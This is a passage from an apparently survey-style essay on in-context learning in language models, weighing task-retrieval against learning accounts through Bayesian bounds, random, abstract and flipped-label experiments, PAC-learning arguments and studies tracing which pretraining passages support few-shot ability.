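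Evidence that a model behaves like a Bayesian predictor does not show which reading is correct, because such a predictor can spread its prior over a short list of tasks or over every possible straight line. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes research in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor even on kinds of function absent from their pretraining.

### How finely to count tasks

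Suppose a prompt labels positive film reviews "foo" and negative ones "bar", and the model labels the next review correctly. Whether the model has done a new task depends on how one describes what it did.

Defined narrowly, the task is to write "foo" after praise and "bar" after criticism. Hardly any text on the web does this, so the prior is zero or close to it, and the model's success is evidence against the retrieval of whole tasks. If the task is defined broadly, as sorting reviews by sentiment with whatever labels the prompt provides, then the model's success is ordinary retrieval, because people constantly sort reviews with stars, thumbs and letter grades and the model has seen them do it many times. The task can also be described as two known tasks in sequence, judging sentiment and then replacing one word with another. Li and colleagues describe relabelled tasks this way but still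 class them as almost certainly absent from pretraining, because the combined task has to appear in the data.

The formula gives opposite results for the two ways of counting tasks. If the labels are blanks for the prompt to fill in, one positive review marked "foo" and one negative review marked "bar" could be enough, although the model might need a few more demonstrations to rule out that the labels track something else, such as the length of the review. If "foo for praise, bar for criticism" is a separate task with a prior of zero, no number of demonstrations is enough.

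Examining the training data or the model's predictions more closely would not settle which count of tasks is right. Tong and colleagues point out that the pretraining objective rewards a model for giving the right probability to the next token and does not determine how the text divides into tasks. One could merge capitals and largest cities into a single task of naming a city in keeping with the earlier pairs, without changing the probability of any text.

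This lets a defender of retrieval change what counts as a seen task after seeing a result. In a blog post about the theory, the Stanford AI Lab discusses an artificial task that maps sports to animals, and vegetables to sports, which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly from examples. The lab suggests that a concept may be a combination of many hidden variables, and that a model could extrapolate by composing general operations such as copying and swapping. This may well be correct, though the lab says the idea needs more work. But it replaces retrieval of whole tasks with retrieval of combinations, which rules out far fewer results. A fair test would have to specify in advance which parts the model knows and how it may combine them.

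### Unfamiliar instructions and unfamiliar tasks

Tong and colleagues (October 2026) distinguish two ways a prompt can fall outside the pretraining support. An instruction is unsupported if pretraining never paired it with the intended task, even though the task itself is familiar. Their example is the Indian English use of "revert" to mean "reply", which could mislead a model whose training data uses the word mainly in programming, where it means "undo". A task is unsupported if its prior is zero.

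They begin with the case in which the instruction and the task are both familiar. For a prompt with N demonstrations, the difference between the probability that the model gives an answer and the probability it would give if it knew the task is eventually at most

β e^(−αN) + ε

The rate α depends on how well a typical demonstration separates the intended task from its closest rival, and β includes everything that does not change with N, such as the prior. In the cities example, α would be ln 5 and β would be 9. ε is the gap between the real model and an ideal Bayesian predictor, and more demonstrations do not necessarily reduce it. The result holds when the list of tasks is finite, each task has a prior above zero, and the demonstrations are drawn independently from the intended task. It also requires that any two tasks on the list tend to produce different demonstrations.

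If pretraining never paired an instruction with the intended task, p(prompt | task) is zero, and the formula rules out that task from the start. Tong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the penalty for an unfamiliar instruction is finite. They represent the instruction as a point in the space of numbers that the network uses for words, and extend the model's scores smoothly to that point from a familiar instruction. Demonstrations can then outweigh the penalty, and the error again shrinks exponentially. For example, if an instruction favoured a rival task by a factor of 1,000, five demonstrations that each favoured the intended task by a factor of five would more than cancel it. Repeating the same unfamiliar instruction before every demonstration adds no further penalty, because the copies count as one piece of evidence. If every demonstration comes with a different unfamiliar instruction,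 the penalties add up along with the evidence, and there is no general guarantee that the demonstrations will outweigh them.

The argument depends heavily on this assumption. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining data cannot determine the size of the penalty, and that the real model also has to stay close to the extended predictor. To examine how smoothly one real model behaves, they gradually blended the instruction "Perform addition modulo 17." into its subtraction counterpart inside Qwen3-4B. The log-probability of the correct answer changed more than five times as fast in the middle of the path as near the addition instruction. Small departures from a familiar instruction therefore seem fairly harmless, but a larger one could carry a considerable penalty.

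They also gave Qwen3-235B three-digit additions written with the wrong operator. When every demonstration used "×" but gave the sum as its answer, the model's confidence in the digits of the correct answer was unstable at first and steadied as the number of demonstrations rose towards 50. When the operator varied between "×", "/" and "−", the model's confidence remained erratic. The theory predicts this pattern, but the test used one fixed query, and nobody outside the company that trained Qwen can check whether such mismatches occur in its training text.

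Another test kept the number of demonstrations the same and varied how clearly they identified the task, which was to name the sport associated with a country. Qwen3-235B was right 20 per cent of the time with eight examples that could fit several rules, and 60 per cent with eight that pointed clearly to one. Increasing the number of ambiguous examples from two to eight did not help this model. These results fit the idea that demonstrations work by ruling out rival tasks, but a model that learned the task from the examples would also do better with clearer ones.

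### Reaching a new task through familiar steps

For unsupported tasks, Tong and colleagues accept the consequence of a zero prior. The ideal predictor can only mix the answers of tasks it knows, and no prompt will make it select one it doesn't. Their way round this is a plan. If someone breaks the new task into K steps that are each in the pretraining support, the model can identify and carry out one step at a time. The total error is then at most the sum of the errors of the steps:

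sum over steps k of (β_k e^(−α_k N) + ε_k)

Each step has its own rate, constant and model error, so one badly identified step can make the final answer wrong, and an unnecessarily long plan has more steps that can fail. The theory assumes that the model receives the plan and does not explain how the model might discover one.

The test used small transformers that had learned only three operations on the numbers from 0 to 16, wrapping round after 16: adding 1, doubling, and subtracting 3. In that order, the operations turn x into 2x − 1, which the models had never been trained on as a single task. Some prompts asked for 2x − 1 directly. Others took the models through the three familiar steps, or through three steps that also lead to 2x − 1 but start with two unfamiliar operations. The table gives the average error rates, compared with about 0.94 for blind guessing.

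| Demonstrations | Direct answer | Three familiar steps | Plan with two unfamiliar steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.456 | 0.877 |
| 8 | 0.966 | 0.038 | 0.900 |
| 64 | 0.965 | 0.008 | 0.898 |

Sixty-four demonstrations of the whole task did not improve the models' direct answers, even though the models knew every operation it required. The unfamiliar plan has as many steps as the familiar one, so writing out intermediate results cannot by itself explain the benefit. For these models, the combination reading holds when the steps are explicit but not when the model has to combine them internally. A large language model has seen many tasks composed of other tasks and might well be able to combine steps either way.

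Tong and colleagues found a similar contrast when Llama 3.2 3B added seven-digit numbers. Compared with answering directly, the model did better with a plan made of operations it could do reliably and worse with a plan that required hard intermediate sums. But they had trained the model on 10,000 extra examples of each operation in the better plan and none for the worse one, so the result mostly confirms that a plan's success depends on how well the model can do its steps.

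### Learning in the formal sense

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) argues that in-context learning satisfies a formal definition of learning that does not involve weights. The definition comes from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner sees some labelled examples and then has to label new inputs. It has learned the task if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on the new inputs is at most ε, where δ and ε are small tolerances chosen beforehand. In de Wynter's version, this must hold even if the new inputs come from a different distribution than the examples.

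The definition does not restrict how the learner gets from the examples to its answers, so we can treat the model and its prompt together as the learner, with the demonstrations as its training set, even though the weights never change. We then need experiments to find out whether a particular model stays within the error bound on a particular task.

*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) gives a PAC definition of learning from prompts and proves that a pretrained model can meet it. This answers the objection that nothing can count as learning without a change to the weights. Xie and colleagues had shown only what happens as the number of examples goes to infinity, whereas Wies and colleagues showed that the number needed grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. Their proof assumes that the pretraining text is a mixture of distinguishable tasks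 and that every task has a prior above some minimum. They concluded that in-context learning in this setting is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". This is consistent with the retrieval view, because selecting a task from a fixed list, which counts as retrieval under the latent-task formula, can also be PAC learning.

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* measured how well models do when the prompt has to supply nearly all the information. It tested four models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE), with 1.89 million predictions from each. Most of the nine tasks required a yes or no answer. One, known as parity, was to decide whether a string of binary digits has an even number of zeros. Others were to find a fixed pattern in a string, check whether one string is the reverse of another, and check a route through a maze. A program generated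 the data from arbitrary symbols, and a small share of the labels was deliberately wrong, so that memorized answers could be detected. The prompts had between 0 and 100 demonstrations. Some included a description of the task, some had only demonstrations, and some had random words in place of the description. Each task had five test sets, ranging from inputs like the demonstrations to very different ones.

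Accuracy generally rose with the number of demonstrations, and the best averages mostly came with 50 to 100, far more than the handful people usually put in a prompt. The differences between models and between prompts also shrank as demonstrations were added. Prompts with random words in place of the description eventually did almost as well as prompts with a real one. This agrees with Tong and colleagues' result that a fixed instruction matters less as evidence from the demonstrations builds up.

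The results varied a lot between tasks. The best average accuracy across the four models was 94 per cent for finding a pattern but only 63 per cent for checking a complete route through a maze, although the two problems belong to the same formal class of difficulty. It was 61 per cent for reversed strings, where guessing would give about 50, and 16 per cent for computing a vending machine's final balance, where extra demonstrations hardly helped. Accuracy also fell as the test inputs became less like the demonstrations, most steeply when the models were prompted to reason step by step. Older methods such as decision trees beat the models' best average on several tasks, but they had 2,000 training examples, while the models had at most 100.

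From this, de Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning, but not robust learning, because the models pick up on regularities in the prompt that do not always hold for new inputs. The conclusion covers single calls to models that are now old. De Wynter did not test models trained to reason at length, but conjectures that they would do better and still be inconsistent across tasks.

Part of the rise in accuracy must have come simply from the first few extra demonstrations teaching the models to reply with a valid label. The scoring counted any output in the wrong format as an error, and with two demonstrations and no description, average accuracy on one maze task was 9 per cent, far below chance. Demonstrations had similarly stopped earlier models from continuing in French when asked to translate. Invalid output also affects a control in which a version of Qwen2 with random weights,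 and so no pretraining, scored zero on five of the tasks. It produced fragments of unrelated words rather than guessing a label. The control confirms that a model needs pretraining, which all five readings of retrieval already assume.

The main results count against the narrowest reading, since the answers to thousands of randomly generated strings cannot all have been in the pretraining text. They are weaker evidence against the retrieval of whole tasks, because parity, string reversal and path checking are standard computer science exercises that textbooks and programming sites explain how to do. A model could do well on the same test by recognizing parity from the demonstrations and applying a method it learned in pretraining.

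## Experiments that give the model wrong or meaningless labels

Parity and string reversal are imperfect tests of the retrieval view, because a model may have learned either one from a textbook. Another test keeps a familiar task but changes the labels in the demonstrations. If demonstrations only identify a task the model already knows, which label goes with which input should matter little. A model that has to learn the task from the demonstrations should do much worse when the labels are wrong.

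Pan and colleagues' equation for task recognition leaves out the pairing of inputs with labels, so it predicts that wrong labels of any kind will make no difference. The latent-task formula includes the pairing, so its prediction depends on the pattern of the errors. Suppose a model has learned both ordinary sentiment labelling and a reversed version in which praise is labelled "negative", and each label in the prompt shifts the odds between them by a factor of five. If the prompt contains 16 film reviews with random labels, about eight labels favour each version. The evidence cancels, and the model relies on its prior, which heavily favours ordinary labelling. If all 16 labels are wrong, the odds shift towards the reversed version by a factor of 5^16, or about 150 billion, which is more than enough to overcome a prior of one in a million. Random labels could therefore make no difference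 to a model that uses every pair, but consistently flipped labels would.

### Random labels

The best-known test is in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which used 26 datasets and six language models, from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Sixteen datasets involved classification, such as detecting hate speech, and ten were multiple choice. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, either with correct labels or with labels drawn at random from the task's label set. The researchers used each model with both a direct method, which compares the probability of each label given the input, and a channel method, which compares the probability of the input given each label.

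Random labels lowered the scores of nearly all the models by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In follow-up tests on nine of the datasets, even demonstrations with only wrong labels were better than none. When every label was wrong, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97 per cent of the benefit of demonstrations in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification.

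Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. With the direct method, replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the model the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. This conclusion is close to Pan and colleagues' definition of task recognition.

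The set of labels also strongly influences newer models. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, replicated the random-label result on base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and tried other patterns of labels. In one task, the model had to name an animal from a description such as "barks, fetches sticks". When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was at most 12 per cent in all six models, compared with 51 to 86 per cent when the prompt included both labels. When the labels were five nonsense words in no consistent order, four models gave those words 42 to 67 per cent of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2 per cent. Liu considers this inconsistent with the Bayesian theory of Xie and colleagues, but a Bayesian predictor could infer from such a prompt that the answer is always one of the nonsense words.

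Min and colleagues' averages conceal a lot of variation. In some of their classification tests with the direct method, the smaller models were hardly better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so random labels had little accuracy to take away. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, varied the share of correct labels on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the results:

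accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × percentage of correct labels

The slope β₁, called sensitivity, is how many points of accuracy are lost for each additional percentage point of wrong labels. Across all the datasets it was as high as 0.309, so going from all correct to all wrong labels would lower accuracy by about 31 points. On individual datasets it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, on a hate speech dataset. Datasets with a sensitivity below 0.1 were mostly ones the models could hardly classify.

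They also calculated how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on correct labels. If a model scores 50 with no demonstrations, 70 with random labels and 80 with correct ones, the correct labels account for 10 of the 30 points gained, or one third. This share also varied widely between datasets. Some of the disagreement with Min and colleagues comes from differences in method and measure. Yoo and colleagues mostly measured accuracy with the direct method, while the earlier paper's main chart for GPT-3 used the channel method, which Yoo and colleagues found less sensitive to wrong labels.

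Accuracy can also miss an effect, because a model may give the same answer with less confidence. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured the probability that models gave to the correct label. They tested the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families on nine tasks, with every number of demonstrations that fitted in the context window. For LLaMA-2 70B, random labels lowered the average log-probability of the correct label on all nine tasks. On SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, it fell by 0.51, so the typical probability fell by about 40 per cent. Smaller models that could do the task usually showed a drop too. The effect grew with the number of demonstrations, so Min and colleagues' limit of 16 probably made it look smaller.

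### Correct, random and abstract labels

Pan and colleagues designed their experiment to measure task recognition and task learning separately. Their 16 classification datasets covered sentiment, toxic language, topic, stance, and whether one sentence follows from or paraphrases another. They tested four sizes of GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), four of LLaMA (7 to 65 billion), and six of OPT, a family of open models from Meta (350 million to 66 billion). Each prompt had 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations with correct, random or abstract labels. The invented prompt below has only two demonstrations.

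| Labels | Prompt | Answer that counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A warm and funny film. The sentiment is positive. I left after an hour. The sentiment is negative. The best film of the year. The sentiment is | positive |
| Random | A warm and funny film. The sentiment is negative. I left after an hour. The sentiment is negative. The best film of the year. The sentiment is | positive |
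| Abstract | A warm and funny film. Label: 1. I left after an hour. Label: 0. The best film of the year. Label: | 1 |

With random labels, the task is still recognizable but the pairing of inputs and labels is useless, so Pan and colleagues used accuracy in this condition to measure task recognition. The abstract prompt uses numbers as labels and never mentions sentiment. Only the pairs show which number means positive, so they used accuracy with this prompt to measure task learning. They reassigned the numbers for every test prompt because digits also have associations from pretraining, such as a bias of 0 towards negative.

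Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of demonstrations increased. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with eight demonstrations, was about 10 points better than guessing. Accuracy with abstract labels usually started lower but rose steeply with both model size and the number of demonstrations. In the largest models with 32 demonstrations, it was well above accuracy with random labels. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones, while LLaMA 65B still did worse. Accuracy with abstract labels improved more for sentiment than for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

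The results support Min and colleagues' conclusion for small models, where correct and random labels gave nearly equal accuracy with eight demonstrations. In larger models, correct labels became increasingly useful, but random ones did not.

Recognition may still be improving even though the line for random labels is flat. A large model that uses the pairs will also use the wrong ones, which could cancel out any improvement in recognizing the task. Kossen and colleagues point out that a capable model might even detect that the answers are random and imitate them. A smaller problem is that the abstract condition removes both the familiar labels and the wording about sentiment, so a low score could be due to either change.

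*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) examines the two abilities inside the network. It reports that the correct label becomes more probable than the wrong one after only a few layers, while the task's labels become more probable than unrelated words much later. The paper calls this second effect "recognition", which is narrower than Pan and colleagues' definition. A model could have identified the task, in Pan and colleagues' sense, well before the task's labels became the most probable words.

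### Recognition and learning during pretraining

If recognition and learning are separate abilities, pretraining might improve one while weakening the other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, looked for this in 11 open models, using 17 copies of each that its developers had saved at intervals during pretraining. They tested every copy with Pan and colleagues' three kinds of label. They counted competition between the two abilities when accuracy with random labels and accuracy with abstract labels moved in opposite directions from one copy to the next, each by more than one percentage point.

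Every model Wang and colleagues checked showed some competition, and a few showed it more than half the time. They measured its intensity by dividing the loss in one ability by the gain in the other. For example, if accuracy with abstract labels rises by four points while accuracy with random labels falls by two, the intensity is 0.5. Models with a higher average intensity tended to have lower in-context accuracy at the end of pretraining, with a correlation of −0.591. Within the Pythia family, where the models differ only in size, competition began earlier in larger models but was mostly less intense. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models have enough capacity to give each ability its own resources.

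This is weak evidence that the abilities compete for capacity. Two unrelated scores that fluctuate at random would also move in opposite directions about half the time, and a correlation across at most 11 models is very uncertain. The two abilities also usually peak at different points in pretraining, which is a more practical result. The researchers combined the copy best at recognition with the copy best at learning, and found that two small models could outperform a single model with more than twice as many parameters. Some of this gain may just come from combining two models, which often improves accuracy anyway.

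### Flipped labels

Flipped labels make the demonstrations conflict with what the model learned in pretraining. In the film example, every favourable review would be labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, using six datasets and 16 demonstrations per class. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the flipped demonstrations would score below 50 per cent.

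Accuracy for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with correct labels to 22.5 per cent with flipped ones. Reversing every answer would have brought it to 9.7 per cent. Accuracy fell to 31 per cent for one of Google's PaLM models, but only to about the level of guessing for the largest GPT-3 model, and small models changed their answers little. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override the meanings that labels have from pretraining. When they replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", small models lost more accuracy than large ones, in line with Pan and colleagues' results.

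Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did better than the base version with "foo" and "bar" as labels, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. But it did not follow flipped labels often enough to bring its accuracy below chance, probably because tuning on ordinary labels strengthened their usual meanings. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow flipped ones, even though this training included no flipped labels. Instruction tuning does not always prevent a model from following flipped labels, since text-davinci-002, which did follow them, belonged to OpenAI's instruction-tuned InstructGPT family.

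Kossen and colleagues dispute the division between large and small models. In their tests, smaller models could also follow flipped labels better than chance. But the models remained less certain of the flipped answers than of ordinary ones, and adding demonstrations stopped narrowing the gap before the context window was full. An instruction explaining the flip helped when there were few demonstrations but made no difference when there were many. The models learned the arbitrary labels A and B equally easily whichever way they were assigned, as expected if pretraining had given them no preference between the two.

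They concluded that preferences from pretraining have a permanent effect that demonstrations cannot fully overcome. "Permanent" may be too strong, since the short context windows of the time limited the number of demonstrations. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model eventually followed flipped labels for financial sentiment, though this took many more demonstrations than adopting a persona did. This doesn't show that the model became as certain of the flipped answers as of the ordinary ones.

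Kossen and colleagues also switched between ordinary and flipped labels partway through a prompt. After equal numbers of each, the models favoured whichever kind came last. Under the latent-task formula with independent demonstrations, order does not affect the odds, so this is further evidence that the models do not follow the formula exactly.

### Flipped labels in later models

Later experiments mostly support the finding that size matters, but their results differ on how large a model must be to learn flipped labels. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the flipped-label test on base and chat models with 16 demonstrations, and also found that larger models are more easily swayed. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reported that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters learned flipped labels on tasks that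 depend on understanding a text. The models tested included state-space models, which use a different mechanism from the transformer's attention. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), by contrast, found that prompting alone did very poorly on one reasoning task with yes and no reversed.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using up to eight demonstrations. On SST-2, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was right 92.5 per cent of the time with correct labels and 47.4 per cent with flipped ones. Its average accuracy over eight datasets fell from 79.3 to 52.8 per cent. Krishna Kumar takes this as proof that small models cannot override the meanings of labels from a few demonstrations. The paper's main statistic, an override rate of exactly zero, cannot support that conclusion.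 It counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible. The prompts also included an instruction to classify sentiment in the ordinary way, which contradicted the flipped demonstrations.

An accuracy near 50 per cent could mean that the demonstrations had destroyed the model's ability to do the task, or that they were pulling against pretraining with about equal force. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found the second in three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the label that fits the demonstrations minus that of the other label, on prompts with 12 demonstrations. If R is the pull of the demonstrations and P is the pull of the labels' ordinary meanings, then

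margin with ordinary labels = R + P

margin with flipped labels = R − P

R was between 2.7 and 2.9 and P between 2.2 and 2.7, so the two nearly cancelled when the labels were flipped. The models therefore showed little preference for either answer, even though the demonstrations strongly influenced them. In one family of models, the margin with flipped labels rose as size increased from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues' threshold therefore looks more like the point at which the demonstrations begin to outweigh the labels' meanings than the first appearance of a new ability.

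Larger recent models can follow reassigned labels if the rest of the prompt is consistent with them. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, asked models to sort political texts using written definitions of each category, then attached the definitions to different labels. Without demonstrations, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions on only 3 to 13 per cent of the texts, depending on the dataset. With demonstrations that still had the old labels, its F1 score under the new scheme was at most 0.025. When the demonstrations were relabelled to match the new definitions, the score rose to between 0.485 and 0.704, not far below its original scores of 0.551 to 0.774. The scores of Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model tested, changed in the same direction, but it is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

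### Known distinctions under new names

A model that consistently follows abstract or flipped labels must be using the input-label pairs in the prompt, but it hasn't necessarily learned a new concept. It can already tell praise from criticism, so to label film reviews 1 or 0 it only has to work out which number means praise. Whether this counts as a new task depends on whether the same classification with different labels is treated as a separate task.

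Gao and Gao traced how this works inside the network. In their prompts, sentences from two classes, such as favourable and unfavourable, had invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". Attention heads in the middle layers wrote each sentence's class into the model's internal representation of the label that followed it. When the model reached the new sentence, heads in later layers compared its class with the stored ones and copied the matching label.

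To check what the table stored, Gao and Gao replaced a demonstration's sentence and kept its label. A sentence of the opposite class changed the margin by 2.87, while a different sentence of the same class and length changed it by only 0.08. The model was therefore attaching the label to the class, not to the particular sentence. The classes included topic, sentiment and whether a sentence was in English or Spanish, which a language model has many chances to learn in pretraining. The pairing of a class with "foo" came from the prompt, so for this kind of task the retrieval view seems right about where the concept comes from but wrong about the label.

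Mishra and colleagues chose demonstrations that resembled the text to be classified. They compared the language model with a simple program that gave each text the most common label among its demonstrations. On two of the three datasets, the program achieved 74 to 93 per cent of the improvement that Mistral-7B got from the demonstrations. A model could therefore follow new labels fairly well by copying them from similar texts. The researchers acknowledge that their reassigned labels test a new mapping, not new category boundaries.

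Most of these experiments change the required response but keep the inputs and categories familiar. A harder test uses a category the model could not have learned in advance. Kossen and colleagues asked models to identify who wrote each of a set of private messages between two of the paper's authors. The messages could not have been in any pretraining text. All the LLaMA-2 models did better than guessing, and their accuracy rose with model size and with the number of example messages. The models may have relied on familiar differences, such as punctuation or formality, but they still had to work out from the prompt which of these separated the two writers, which takes more than learning a new name for a known category.

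Wei and colleagues also tested linear classification, a task further from familiar categories, in which the label depends on a weighted sum of the numbers in the input. Sufficiently large models could do this with labels that had no relation to the task. Word associations would not help here, and the particular weights were very unlikely to be in the pretraining text. The result is therefore compatible with retrieval only in the broadest sense, in which the model retrieves a general procedure for learning from examples.

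## Which pretraining documents support learning from examples

A model acquires any general procedure for learning from examples, and any particular task it recognizes, from its pretraining text. Experiments that alter the prompt can't show which parts of that text were responsible, so several groups have studied the text itself. Some trace a model's behaviour back to individual passages, and others change the text and measure the effect on the model.

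### Finding helpful passages by their gradients

In *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, Han, Simig and colleagues (2023) searched part of the pretraining text of Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model for passages that improve the model's in-context learning when it trains on them again. They call these passages supportive pretraining data.

Their method compares gradients. The loss on a text is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct tokens. The gradient has one number for each weight and describes how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, so if two texts have gradients that point the same way, a training step on one should also lower the loss on the other. The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity:

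cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (|g| |h|)

Here g is the gradient for a pretraining passage and h is the gradient for a set of few-shot prompts. The result is 1 when g and h point in the same direction, and 0 when a small training step on the passage would neither help nor harm the few-shot answers.

For each task, Han and colleagues built few-shot prompts from 500 labelled examples and computed the gradient of the loss on the correct answers. They selected the 400 pretraining passages whose gradients were most similar to it and trained the model briefly on them. They then recomputed the few-shot gradient in the changed model and selected another 400, for up to five rounds. They searched 2.5 million passages of 2,048 tokens each, about 3 per cent of OPT's pretraining text, and selected fewer than 2,000 per task. Training on the selected passages took at most 125 updates, but the search for a single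 task took about a week on 32 GPUs.

The researchers chose the six classification tasks from 17 tasks on which demonstrations clearly improved OPT's accuracy. Each prompt had four demonstrations per class and no instruction. As a control, they trained the model on equal numbers of randomly chosen passages.

| Task | Few-shot, selected passages | Few-shot, random passages | Zero-shot, original model | Zero-shot, selected passages |
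|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 83.2 | 75.9 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| News topic | 75.4 | 73.8 | 46.1 | 44.1 |
| Story coherence | 67.5 | 65.3 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Spam detection | 64.7 | 46.6 | 44.4 | 43.8 |
| Tweet sentiment | 66.7 | 66.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Checking answers about tweets | 61.3 | 61.3 | 50.4 | 50.3 |

The selected passages beat random ones by more than one standard deviation on the first four tasks. The margins are probably slightly overstated, because Han and colleagues reported the best result from one to five rounds. The large gain in spam detection may reflect a corrected preference for one label as well as better use of demonstrations, since the original model was right only 45.1 per cent of the time on this two-way choice.

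Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. Passages selected for the news-topic task raised accuracy on spam detection to 59.2 per cent, compared with 46.6 for random passages, and also helped with film reviews. But passages selected for spam detection lowered accuracy on tweet sentiment. The selected text therefore seems to support abilities that are partly general and partly task-specific.

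Zero-shot accuracy barely changed, which Han and colleagues take as evidence that the passages improved the model's use of demonstrations and not its knowledge of the tasks. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the prompts had no instruction or demonstrations and so gave little indication of the task. The model scored between 44 and 51 per cent on five of the six tasks. A model that had become better at judging sentiment might score no higher if the prompt did not indicate that sentiment was what it should judge.

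### Topic, rare words and distant context

Han and colleagues used the selected passages to test two explanations of what demonstrations do. The first, which they take from Xie and colleagues and from Min and colleagues, is that demonstrations help the model locate a domain or concept it learned in pretraining. If so, the supportive passages should come from the same domain as the task. For example, text resembling film reviews should help with a task about film reviews.

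The rival account comes from research on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. A looser form of this copying could give a new input the label of a similar demonstration. The pretraining passages that strengthen this skill could be on any topic.

The researchers measured closeness of topic with MAUVE, which scores how similar two collections of text are. For five of the six tasks, the selected passages were no closer to the task than random passages, and for film reviews they were further away.

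The selected passages did differ from random ones in their vocabulary. Their Zipf coefficient, which measures how steeply word frequency falls from the most common word to the rarest, was lower for all six tasks, so rare words made up a larger share of the text.

They also differed in how much the model gained from distant context. Han and colleagues calculated this gain as

gain = loss with a short context − loss with a long context

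The short context averaged 128 tokens and the long one up to 1,024. If the loss on a token falls from 3.0 to 2.7 when the model can use the longer context, the gain is 0.3. The selected passages had smaller gains than random ones, and the difference grew with context length. This seems odd for text that helps a model learn to use its prompt. Han and colleagues suggest that the earlier parts of these passages contain distractions, so the model has to learn which parts matter, much as it must pick out the relevant demonstrations in a prompt. They note that a low gain can also mean the earlier text is irrelevant.

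The study thus traces gains in in-context learning to particular pretraining passages, but it is evidence against the simple view that a model given film reviews draws on passages about films. It is weaker evidence against the latent-task formula, which has one term for inferring the task and another for performing it, because text on any subject could improve the inference. The model had also finished pretraining before the search began, so it may have learned to judge sentiment from reviews long before, in which case a few hundred more reviews would add little. Han and colleagues acknowledge that passages they did not count as supportive could have been supportive at an earlier stage.

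Their analysis of vocabulary and context is also correlational. They did not test whether passages selected for rare words alone helped, and they studied only one model and only classification. The choice of attribution method may also matter. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind may give an incomplete view of which data influenced a model.

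### When on-topic text helps

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) at the Korean company Naver had already found a similar separation between topic and few-shot ability. In *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, they pretrained versions of HyperCLOVA, a Korean model similar to GPT-3, on different collections of text drawn from blogs, news, community forums, reader comments, question-and-answer pages, encyclopedias and a set of public Korean datasets. Most of the models had 1.3 billion parameters. In one test, the models sorted news headlines into seven topics, with either no demonstrations or 70. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, on which always choosing the most common topic would score about 8.

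| Pretraining text | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| News | 48.0 | 14.4 |
| Blogs | 49.3 | 60.7 |
| Questions and answers | 36.1 | 9.2 |
| Encyclopedias | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Questions and answers, encyclopedias | 37.7 | 42.8 |
| Questions and answers, encyclopedias, news | 51.9 | 27.5 |
| Full mixture | 42.8 | 59.6 |

The model trained on news classified headlines fairly well without demonstrations but much worse with them. Adding news to a training set of questions and encyclopedias raised the zero-shot score by 14 points and lowered the few-shot score by 15. Few-shot scores varied a lot with the choice of demonstrations, so small differences mean little, but these drops are large. Training on news evidently taught the models about the topic without teaching them to use a list of examples.

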